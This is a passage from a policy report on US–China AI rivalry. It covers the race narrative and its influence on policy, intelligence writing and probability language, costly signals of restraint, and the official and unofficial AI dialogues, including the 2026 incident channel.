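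Kuiken's argument goes further, because it doesn't depend on what China intends. He told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. On this view, losing a race to AGI would be so harmful that the United States should prepare for what China could do, whatever its leaders currently plan. Intentions can change within months, while data centres take years to build. DeepSeek's success, two months after the report, showed that such surprises happen. Randall Schriver, the other commissioner in the Axios interview, worried more about being "complacent and asleep at the switch" than about moving too fast.

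This is a good reason to prepare, but not necessarily to race. Washington could also prepare by protecting its laboratories from theft, keeping its lead in chips and watching Chinese computing power more closely. These steps would all help if China started a crash programme, and none requires the United States to start one first.

Estimates of capability can also be wrong. In the late 1950s American officials warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, which helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. Lovely points out that the Soviet Union actually had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. He uses the story against the race narrative, but it damages Kuiken's argument just as much, because the mistake was about capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and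 Dung, 2026) observes that AI is harder to count than missiles. A government that plans for a rival's AI capabilities may therefore be relying on guesses about them.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: the United States might lose it, it might lead to war, and people might lose control of the AI. They conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that Washington should avoid provoking it. They disagree with Kuiken largely about how Beijing would respond. An American crash programme would be an expensive precaution if China kept hedging whatever Washington did, but if China responded with its own crash programme, the American one would help cause the disaster it was meant to guard against. A prudent planner therefore still needs to estimate China's intentions.

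### How far the narrative caused the policies

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues show that companies used the race narrative and often got policies they wanted, but it is harder to show that the narrative was the reason.

| Policy | Evidence that the narrative mattered | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon requests for AI money rise from about $800 million (2021) to $1.8 billion (2024) | Palantir and Scale AI cited China when asking for more | The defence secretary had cited China's ambitions in 2019 |
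| Chip controls, October 2022 | People from bodies that had warned about China helped to write them | The administration may have hired them because it already agreed |
| Veto of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 | A campaign backed by investors said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | The governor's main stated objection was that it regulated models by size |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Companies had asked for similar measures in similar language | Several officials came from the industry and may have needed no persuading |
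| Proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | The House passed it after supporters warned of losing to China | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |

The case that the narrative influenced policy is strongest for the chip controls. A commission under Eric Schmidt called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, some of its former staff later worked in the Biden White House, and Biden's senior aides told reporters that their AI policy was about keeping China from getting there first. The former staff could have carried the narrative into policy, and the aides described their own motives. But people can misremember their motives or make them sound better, and the controls also had military purposes.

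The narrative does not always get a policy passed. Ninety-nine senators voted against the ban on state laws, which is at odds with the "open secret" that Sacks, the New America researcher, described in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The narrative has also accompanied opposite policies on chips. One administration tightened sales and the next loosened them, so something else must explain the change. This record fits well with Edelman's description of the race as a "rationalization of policy" in the United States.

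Better evidence would come from officials' records showing that someone changed position after hearing the argument, or from comparing bills whose opponents mentioned China with similar bills whose opponents did not. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is also one of the organisations in the story. The article discloses this and criticises the network that the funder supported.

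### What readers do with the evidence

Even if the analyst avoids all these distortions and a well-sourced assessment reaches the right policymaker, the reader's existing beliefs can determine how it affects his opinion.

For *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun ran two survey experiments on Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. In standard theory, a costly signal, such as a concession, means the same thing to everyone who sees it, so it should bring opinions closer together. In the experiments, costly signals drove opinions apart, because the people who changed their minds most were those who had needed reassurance least, while those who distrusted Iran tended to discount the signal.

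This evidence comes from ordinary Americans and concerns Iran, so it may not apply to officials or to China. The difference between officials and the public may matter less than it seems. Kertzer later compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups decide. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel experiments in China and the United States, and found the psychology of the security dilemma in both publics. They also found that asking people to take the other side's perspective, a common remedy, can backfire when people feel that the other side threatens their identity or goals.

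An assessment of China's AI policy will probably meet the same resistance. A reader who thinks China is racing to AGI can dismiss Beijing's open models as a way to capture markets, while one who doubts it may find them more reassuring than they should. The analyst can't remove these beliefs, but can ask readers beforehand what evidence would count against them, since evidence is harder to dismiss after agreeing that it would matter.

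Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence agencies judge an adversary's intentions by counting its weapons, while leaders trust their own theories and personal impressions. Ronald Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, came to see Soviet intentions as less hostile largely through their dealings with Mikhail Gorbachev. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had access to much the same intelligence but did not change his mind. In the Carter administration, Zbigniew Brzezinski and Cyrus Vance drew different conclusions from the same Soviet conduct in Africa.

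An estimate of Chinese computing power may therefore satisfy an agency but have little effect on a president who has just spent a day with Xi. An analyst writing for the president should explain which of Xi's remarks at that meeting were new, which he makes to every visitor, and what China has done since.

### Words for probability

Readers also disagree about what words for probability mean. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the office responsible, had meant about a 65 percent chance. He learned that a State Department official had taken it to mean a much lower chance, so he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent. In a later test that Heuer describes, 23 NATO officers who were used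 to reading intelligence reports assigned percentages to such phrases. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely over the others.

Official scales have not stopped readers from misinterpreting words like "likely". The American intelligence agencies' writing standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, while the British scale defines it as 55 to 75 percent. Few readers have either definition in mind. In *Verbal probabilities* (Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, 2019), 924 people read statements that used the American terms. Without guidance, their interpretations matched the official meaning 32 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when the range appeared in brackets beside the word. Putting the scale behind a link or in a pop-up note helped little.

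The problem also occurs in other languages. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the probability terms of the UN's climate panel in 24 countries and 17 languages. People across these countries interpreted the terms as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, and adding numbers brought their interpretations closer to the intended meanings. Translation can cause further distortion. The common Chinese word *keneng* (可能) can mean anything from "might" to "probably", so a translator who chooses one of these adds an estimate that the Chinese author did not make.

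Some analysts resist giving numerical estimates because numbers seem too precise. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) tested this objection with 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding the forecasts to the broad categories that words express made them less accurate, so at least some of the precision was real. In separate experiments on national security professionals, Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser found that numbers made decision-makers more cautious about risky action and more willing to gather information. But when people had to produce the estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor at estimating. That overconfidence is a better reason to check analysts' estimates than to replace the numbers with words.

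### Drafting the assessment

The following paragraph about China's AGI plans is invented, but it makes common mistakes.

> Beijing has made clear that it is racing to build AGI. Its new Five-Year Plan commits China to this goal, and there is a serious possibility that a secret crash programme is under way. Analysts have high confidence that China may soon overtake the United States.

The writer presents an inference as something Beijing has announced, and reports a commitment to something the planners were only "exploring." The reader cannot tell that a translator chose the term "AGI." Different people will take "serious possibility" to mean different probabilities, as they did in 1951, and "high confidence that China may" sounds firm but is compatible with any outcome.

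Here is a better version, with illustrative figures.

> It is very unlikely (5 to 10 percent) that China has a state crash programme to build AGI. In the Five-Year Plan approved on 12 March 2026, the planners call for exploring pathways towards 通用人工智能, which is best translated as "AGI" but could mean "general-purpose AI". They give no agency, budget or deadline, and Beijing has limited purchases of American chips that would speed up the work. The analysts infer that the government is keeping the option of AGI open. They have only moderate confidence in this because total state spending on AGI research is unknown. The best alternative explanation is that Beijing has chosen a long race and is refusing American chips to avoid depending on them. The analysts would raise their estimate of a crash programme above 50 percent if officials pooled scarce chips at one or two laboratories. They see a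 5 percent chance that the central government will announce a dedicated AGI budget by 31 December 2027.

Readers who disagree with this paragraph can identify which part they dispute. They might prefer the translation "general-purpose AI" but accept the facts about money and chips, or accept the translation used here but reject the inference.

Probability and confidence are in separate sentences because probability is how likely something is, while confidence is how good the evidence for that estimate is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. The analyst would have much less confidence in a 10 percent estimate for a hidden AGI programme, since a single reliable report might raise it to 40 percent. The American directive forbids analysts to put the two in the same sentence because readers tend to merge them.

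The alternative interpretation should be one its supporters would recognise. If the writer had chosen "China is lying about everything", the paragraph would have looked balanced without testing the assessment. A long race is a more serious alternative because it explains the limits on chips, which would otherwise be some of the best evidence against a race.

The second version is about three times as long as the first. A busy official may read only its opening sentence, so that sentence gives the main judgement and its probability. The same precaution would have helped with the commission's report, since far more people read a short Reuters story than nearly 800 pages. If the first recommendation had included a sentence such as "The commission has not found evidence of a Chinese AGI programme", Helberg's claim would have been harder to print unchallenged.

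A dated forecast also lets others check the analyst's record. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no AGI budget appears by the end of 2027, an analyst who gave it a 5 percent chance scores 0.0025, and one who gave it 90 percent scores 0.81. A single score may be luck, so an agency needs many forecasts on smaller questions, such as whether a named laboratory will publish its next model's weights by June. A claim like "China is racing towards AGI" can't be scored because it has no date and no agreed test.

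David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit. The analysts were good at telling which events would happen, and senior analysts were better than junior ones. Their main fault was giving probabilities closer to 50 percent than their skill justified. An official who knows this can treat that unit's "likely" as somewhat stronger than it sounds, an adjustment he could not make from a definition of the word alone.

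## Sending a signal that the other side can believe

Even careful analysts get much of their evidence from what the other government chooses to say and do. To be believed, a government with peaceful plans for AI therefore needs to do something that a government with hostile plans would not. This is hard because both gain from looking peaceful, and the hostile one often gains more.

### Why an expensive signal can fail

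Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest country gains 10 if its rival trusts it, because the rival drops its sanctions and spends less on arms. A deceiver gains 15, the same 10 plus 5 from exploiting a rival that has lowered its guard. The rival offers to trust any country that makes a specified sacrifice, such as shutting down a data centre.

| Signal | Honest country's net gain | Deceiver's net gain | Who sends it |
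|---|---|---|---|
| Costs both 8 | 2 | 7 | Both |
| Costs both 12 | −2 | 3 | Only the deceiver |
| Costs both 16 | −6 | −1 | Neither |
| Inspection, which costs the honest country 3 and the deceiver 18 | 7 | −3 | Only the honest country |

If a signal requires the same sacrifice from both countries, it deters the deceiver only when that sacrifice is greater than 15, but the honest country stops sending it at 10. Between 10 and 15, only the deceiver will send the signal, so an analyst who took a large sacrifice as proof of goodwill would trust the wrong country.

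Inspection works as a signal because a deceptive country loses more by accepting it than an honest one does. Both give up staff time and expose trade secrets, but the deceptive country must also abandon its hostile project or risk getting caught. A measure that is easy for an honest country can therefore be more convincing than a burdensome one if it would be much harder on a deceptive country.

### Quek's four mechanisms

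In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong classifies the costs of signals by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what the sender does later. Earlier theory, following the political scientist James Fearon, had two mechanisms, tying hands and sunk costs, and Quek adds two more.

A government ties its hands when it does something that will hurt it later only if it breaks its word, as when a president makes a public promise. Sunk costs are those it incurs now and cannot recover, whatever it does later. Installment costs are those it commits itself to incurring in the future, whatever it does. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Reducible costs are those it incurs now but can partly recover by keeping its word. For example, a country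 that threatens war and builds bomb shelters will get some use from them if it fights. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy moved American personnel's families out of the Guantanamo base. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received a report that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties shortly before he proposed a settlement.

For reassurance, the important difference is whether a signal's cost depends on the government's later conduct. Sunk and installment costs are the same for honest and deceitful governments, so they have the problem shown in the table. Tied hands and reducible costs can be higher for a deceitful government. Most real signals combine several mechanisms. For example, any host of an inspection system pays its yearly running costs, but only a host that cheats has to worry about what the inspectors find.

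Quek tested the mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each person read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat had cost X either nothing, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Mechanism | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
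|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

When the cost was low (2), only reducible costs made a threat more believable. The other three kinds were no more effective at that level than no cost at all, perhaps because a weak signal suggests that the sender is not fully committed. Even a high installment cost did not make a threat clearly more believable than a free one, which Quek attributes to people discounting future payments.

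The scores are more useful for comparing costs within a mechanism than for ranking the mechanisms. A threat that costs nothing is the same under all four mechanisms, but its score ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the scenarios must have influenced the answers. The scores also measure how participants judged threats, whereas the Iran experiments tested reassurances.

### What the two countries have tried in AI

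CSET applied the four mechanisms to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The last column of the table below shows how far the United States and China had got with each by late November 2026.

| Mechanism | Examples from CSET | Between the two countries |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models | Tried, in joint or matching announcements |
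| Sunk costs | Registration rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities | Some spending at home, none of it clearly meant to reassure the other |
| Installment costs | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres | No agreed system |
| Reducible costs | Models whose workings people can interpret, safer design principles | No public case |

The 2024 Lima announcements on human control over nuclear use are the clearest attempt to tie hands, since either government would lose face if caught breaking its word. The September 2026 agreement on an incident channel ties hands more loosely. A channel with permanent staff would be an installment cost, because the governments would have to keep paying for it. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public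 statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The examples of sunk costs come mainly from domestic policy. Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services to undergo assessment and register. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says regulators gradually turned this light requirement into a licensing system by withholding approval. In the United States, the Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. Building test facilities would be a sunk cost and running them would be an installment cost, but the facilities would reassure Beijing only if it could learn something from the tests.

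Chip accounting has the same limitation. China would learn nothing about American data centres from the location checks in the White House's 2025 Action Plan.

The two governments have come closer to installment costs in trade. China gives up some leverage every month that it suspends its ban on selling certain minerals to the United States, and Washington does the same by suspending its rule on blacklisted firms' affiliates. Either government can end its suspension at short notice, and Quek notes that installments of this kind need some other commitment to back them.

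### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

A government shows resolve by convincing its rival that it would fight, and reassures by convincing the rival that their goals are compatible. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) gives three reasons why reassurance is usually harder.

A rising country has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever its long-term aims. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with institutions led by the United States, but some American observers discounted this because a hostile China would have done the same until it was stronger. This doubt does not apply to threats, because a rising country that is willing to fight now will probably be more willing later. In AI, the United States may be the country whose power could suddenly grow, and Beijing would then have the same reason to discount American good behaviour.

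Reassurance is also risky for a government with no hostile plans, because limiting its military AI makes it more vulnerable to every other rival. By contrast, a government that intends to carry out a threat gives up nothing extra by making it, and the weapons it buys to look resolute are useful if war comes. Voters also do less to make assurances credible. They may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but hawkish voters have little reason to punish one who breaks a promise to a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which leaders faced a weaker political penalty for breaking an assurance than for backing down from a threat, or no penalty at all. But at least one survey experiment, by Takei in 2025, found that such penalties can make assurances credible, so the question is still open.

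It can still be hard to know which goal explains an action. China's claims in the South China Sea might be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. Washington cares much more about shipping than about Chinese identity, so a China with hostile aims would have reason to stress identity. The purpose of the American chip controls is also unclear, because an official who wanted economic dominance would still say the controls were about military AI. Governments making threats have more reason to be truthful about their priorities, because they want concessions on the issues they value most.

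Reassurance is still possible in Yoder's account. One way to make it more credible is for the worried state to impose limited restrictions however well its rival behaves. A hostile rival then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so good behaviour is better evidence of friendly intentions. American chip controls could serve this purpose, though Beijing would call them containment. But threats also need reassurance to work. If Chinese officials believe that Washington will tighten the controls whatever they do, they have no reason to make concessions to prevent it.

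### Promising restraint with power one does not yet have

The hardest promise to believe is about what a country will do after AI has made it much stronger. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider an American lead so large that other governments fear a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will necessarily make this possible. But a country that expected the United States to gain such an advantage and use it to destroy that country's sovereignty might start a war while it still could. They define restraint as the United States choosing not to threaten other countries' survival even if it could do so easily.

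They see two obstacles to making such a promise credible. One is that the gain from breaking it may be much larger than any penalty. In their model, an aggressive country gains an amount V by using its advantage and suffers a penalty m for breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. In the earlier example, exploiting a trusting rival was worth 5. If AI raised that to 500, a deceiver would gain 510 from being trusted, and a loss of 18 from an inspection would no longer deter it. Fines are an especially weak penalty, because a country made rich by AI might barely notice one that seems enormous today.

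The other obstacle is that a government can change its mind or lose an election. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, so a Chinese official would be unwise to assume that one president's restraint will continue under the next.

Patell and Guest start with measures that need no major technical advance. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, tell Congress more about its most secret weapons programmes and require consultation before a first strike. A consultation requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill, which never passed, covered only operations "involving members of the armed forces" that last more than a week, so it might not have applied to an attack by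 AI systems that involved no soldiers and ended within an hour.

Their more speculative proposals try to make the penalty larger or the attack impossible:

- In an escrow arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. This is a reducible cost, because the United States keeps the benefit of the chips as long as it behaves.
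- "Active shields" would be weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Both sides would have reason to trick the sensors, so a simpler limit, such as a missile that disables itself over certain territory, might be easier to trust.
- Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike. The nearest precedent is the 2015 UN resolution on Iran, under which sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

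An aggressive government might recover its chips by force or build new weapons without the locks. The escrow would also be a political shock in Washington after the November 2026 limits on sending such chips abroad. Patell and Guest accept that such ideas are well outside normal policy and that it is far from obvious the United States should adopt them.

A promise about future power probably cannot bind a government that is sure to gain overwhelming power and determined to use it. But Beijing can decide against war without being certain of American restraint. Suppose, using invented figures, that a preventive war would do China 10 units of harm and losing its sovereignty would do 100. In the model, China should attack only if it puts the chance of losing its sovereignty above 10 percent. That loss would require AI to make a decisive advantage possible (50 percent), and the United States to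 get it (50 percent) and then use it against China (60 percent). The combined chance is 15 percent. If American restraint cut the last probability to 30 percent, the combined chance would fall to 7.5 percent and war would no longer make sense.

This argument depends on doubt about the technology, and that doubt may not last. If the first two figures rose to 90 percent, the same American restraint would leave the risk at about 24 percent. Such measures are therefore most useful early, before anyone is sure they are needed.

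### How signals go wrong

Governments often send contradictory signals. On 2 June 2026, the US government issued an executive order asking American companies to voluntarily submit new models for 30 days of safety testing before release. Three days later, it issued a national security directive telling agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A Chinese analyst could conclude that Washington wanted AI to be safe for the public but wanted no restrictions on its own use. A Trump memorandum quoted in the blog post *three labs with a plan and a memorandum* supports that reading, promising to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI across intelligence and warfighting domains".

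The H20 episode was another mixed message, because Washington approved the sale but gave an insulting explanation for it. Beijing's signals also conflict, since Xi calls for both human control of AI and faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) noted that, at the September summit, Xi's talk of human control contrasted with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears about AI. Analysts in both capitals could wonder how seriously Washington took the channel it had just agreed to.

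Companies can weaken a government's signal before it is sent. Lobbying reportedly cut the testing period in the June order from 90 days to 30. Companies can also undercut a signal without meaning to. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat human champions at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the victories as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. If Chinese analysts still think this way, an American laboratory's boast about superintelligence could lead them to doubt an official American promise of restraint. American analysts who assume that Beijing directs Chinese companies could likewise mistake Alibaba's talk of superintelligence for a statement of government intent.

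A sacrifice has no effect on a receiver who doesn't notice it. China's licensing system takes its companies time and money, and some of the testing may make models safer. But an American who sees the system only as political censorship will not count any of this as evidence that China cares about safety. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of the model's skill at cyberattacks (*The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE at the University of Maryland, describes the decision). Anthropic gave up sales, but it also gave selected technology partners access so that they could improve their defences. A reader in Beijing might overlook the lost sales and see a group of companies with a powerful weapon that China could not examine.

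Secrecy is the hardest problem, because the evidence that would prove a government's good intentions is often what it most wants to hide. To show that its AI is harmless, the United States would need to convince China that the American systems China knows about cannot or will not be used against it, and that no secret systems exist. Proving either claim could expose military plans or help China build better models. A developer can also cheaply retrain a model after inspectors leave.

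Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* proposes neutral auditors who confirm a claim without publishing all the evidence, gradual exchanges of information in which each side responds to the other's disclosures, and rewards for whistleblowers who report secret data centres. Brundage would start with trials on companies' systems, and takes as a model the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. That worked for explosions because they produce shock waves that instruments can measure from far away, but a training run produces nothing so distinctive.

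More openness could even increase the danger. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to build a dangerous technology. When capabilities are revealed in the model, states that learn they are far apart can be more careful, but those that learn they are nearly level have more reason to cut corners on safety. A government that wants to prove its intentions should therefore look for evidence that does not also reveal exactly how strong it is.

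### A checklist for drafting a signal

Suppose American officials want to reassure China about an AI system that finds flaws in software, and their first draft reads: "The United States develops AI for peaceful and defensive purposes." Any government could say this. The officials can improve the draft by following these steps.

1. Decide what the receiver should believe afterwards, in one sentence. Here it might be that the United States will not use the system to prepare attacks on Chinese power grids.
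2. Ask what a government planning such attacks would do. If it would happily send the same message, add something that would cost it more than it costs an honest one, such as sharing the flaws found in equipment that both countries' grids use.
3. Check that the receiver can see the cost. If the evidence is secret, find a part that can be shown or a third party who can confirm it.
4. Look for anyone who might contradict the message. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) begins with the whole system of companies, workers, governments, universities and think tanks, and the drafters should do the same. At a minimum, they should ask the Pentagon and the companies involved what they plan to announce that month.
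5. State the limits of the promise, including how long it lasts, what would end it and which uses it does not cover. A narrow promise that survives a change of president is worth more than a broad one that does not.
6. Write the Chinese version alongside the English one, and check terms such as *anquan* against the parallel glossaries from Brookings and Tsinghua.
7. Choose the date, the speaker and the channel. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that how a government reveals a capability matters as well as whether it does.
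8. Give the draft a trial reading before sending it.

For the trial reading, the drafters need people who know how Chinese ministries work, such as former diplomats and scholars who have dealt with them for years. These readers should see only what an analyst in Beijing would have, because explanations from the drafters would spoil the test. Each reader should separately write down what the United States wants, the most hostile reading, what the United States appears to give up by making the promise, and what advice a Chinese official would give Xi.

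CSET also recommends trying out costly signals in tabletop exercises and in dialogues with competitor nations, where Chinese experts can respond themselves. Their responses may be tactical, so the drafters should compare them with the private readings. If several readers ask why the promise protects power grids but not banks, the drafters should either add banks or prepare an explanation.

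## Official talks, unofficial dialogues and the AI incident channel

After drafters settle the wording of a message, they must choose who will deliver it. In 1950 Zhou Enlai used the Indian ambassador because Washington and Beijing had no reliable direct channel. They now have several, which differ in the kinds of messages they can carry and how fast a message reaches someone with the power to act on it.

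### Four kinds of channel

Diplomats number talks by who takes part in them. A crisis line has no number, since it exists for emergencies and not for discussion.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it can carry | How a message reaches decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | Officials with instructions | Commitments, proposals, formal complaints | The delegation reports to its own leaders |
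| Track 1.5 | Officials and private experts | Trial proposals that a government can disown | The officials present report back informally |
| Track 2 | Private experts, often including retired officials and officers | Definitions, explanations, ideas that are premature for officials | Experts brief officials or send them papers |
| Crisis line | Duty officers, then commanders or leaders | Urgent facts about one event | A duty officer alerts a superior |

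Only officials can commit their government, so they are the least free to think aloud. If a Chinese diplomat speculates about when China might accept inspections, the Americans may report it as an offer. A professor can safely raise the same question, but the Americans then have to guess whether anyone in Beijing asked the professor to do so.

Remarks are harder to interpret when a meeting mixes officials with people outside government. On 12 November 2026, for example, the Communist Party's International Department hosted a dialogue in Beijing with American party figures, strategists and business people. The subject was not AI. According to CCTV News, the Chinese participants came from government departments, local governments, think tanks, universities and non-governmental bodies. An American who heard an interesting remark there would need to know which of these people had made it before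 deciding how much weight to give it.

### From Geneva to New York

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed official talks on AI in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came from the White House and the State Department. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. Neither side announced a date for another round. The choice of Yang suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with the United States, but the evidence is weak because a foreign ministry would normally lead a first meeting on almost any subject.

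More than two years passed without a second round of talks. The leaders made the Lima announcements on nuclear weapons during that gap, so they could agree on a point about AI without a working dialogue between their officials. After Donald Trump took office in January 2025, the two governments focused mainly on tariffs, chips and rare earths. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start AI talks.

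Those talks began on 20 September 2026 at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang. As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described this as a channel for communication, not a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

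The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention the proposal. On 24 September China's commerce ministry called the session the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It wasn't the first if the Geneva talks count, so Beijing seems to regard the talks under the trade negotiators as a new series.

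In its later explanation of the results, the commerce ministry named He and Bessent as the leaders of the dialogue, a detail missing from the summit texts.

A large advantage of this arrangement over the Geneva talks is that a message can reach either leader in one step, because He Lifeng is a member of the Politburo and Bessent talks regularly to Trump. But neither man runs an army, an intelligence agency or an AI laboratory, and a trade dispute could stop the AI talks along with everything else. China has linked unrelated subjects before. In August 2022, it suspended talks on climate change and cancelled several military ones after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

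### The session due in November

According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, Bessent told CNBC in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI's risks and how to communicate about incidents. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a separate date.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether He and Bessent also held a session of the dialogue. Neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a session or the incident channel. On 24 November, a photo caption on a column by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for that month. The two governments may have met quietly, counted the leaders' conversation as the session, or let the date slip. By contrast, the trade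 council they set up at about the same time had a reported first meeting on 13 November.

American officials claimed two results from Shenzhen, both from the leaders. One was Bessent's disputed statement about human involvement in military decisions. The other was Trump's remark to NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the remark, but it is an aggregator's summary and so a weak source for the exact words. Even if the quotation is accurate, undefined guardrails commit neither government to anything.

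### What Bessent wants and what Trump resists

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. In September he had given examples of such risks, including agents that run out of control and non-state actors in cyberspace. He also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

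Trump has been much less receptive to anything resembling a rule. When he agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week later, The Star ran the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

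Trump can support the channel and still refuse limits, because a notice about an accident does not slow anyone's research. Testing before release is harder to reconcile with refusing limits, because methods that two governments share can turn into standards that companies have to meet. Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, and Trump's objection would apply there. A Chinese official who ranks American speakers by authority should therefore expect progress on alerts before rules.

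### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

American and Chinese experts were discussing military AI unofficially well before their governments were discussing it. Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS began their Track 2 dialogue in October 2019. Its early leaders were John Allen, a retired Marine general who then headed Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The teams met in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, and had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

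The best-known product is the pair of glossaries. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) also describes a scenarios working group that was to simulate typical military uses of AI, find the points of danger and work out emergency procedures. Such exercises would help prepare for an incident channel.

The strongest evidence that unofficial dialogue influenced governments concerns nuclear weapons. In the spring of 2024, shortly before Geneva, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both teams believed humans must control the final decision to use them. Biden and Xi announced the same principle in Lima that November. But the Pentagon had already committed to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the dialogue can't have been the source of the American position. It may have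 helped persuade China's government, but the order of events also fits the possibility that the Chinese experts knew their government had no objection and said so first.

Brookings makes the more modest claim that the teams worked discreetly in part to help the two governments gain confidence in talking directly. This is plausible but hard to test. The long gap after Geneva shows that a productive Track 2 dialogue is not enough to keep official talks going.

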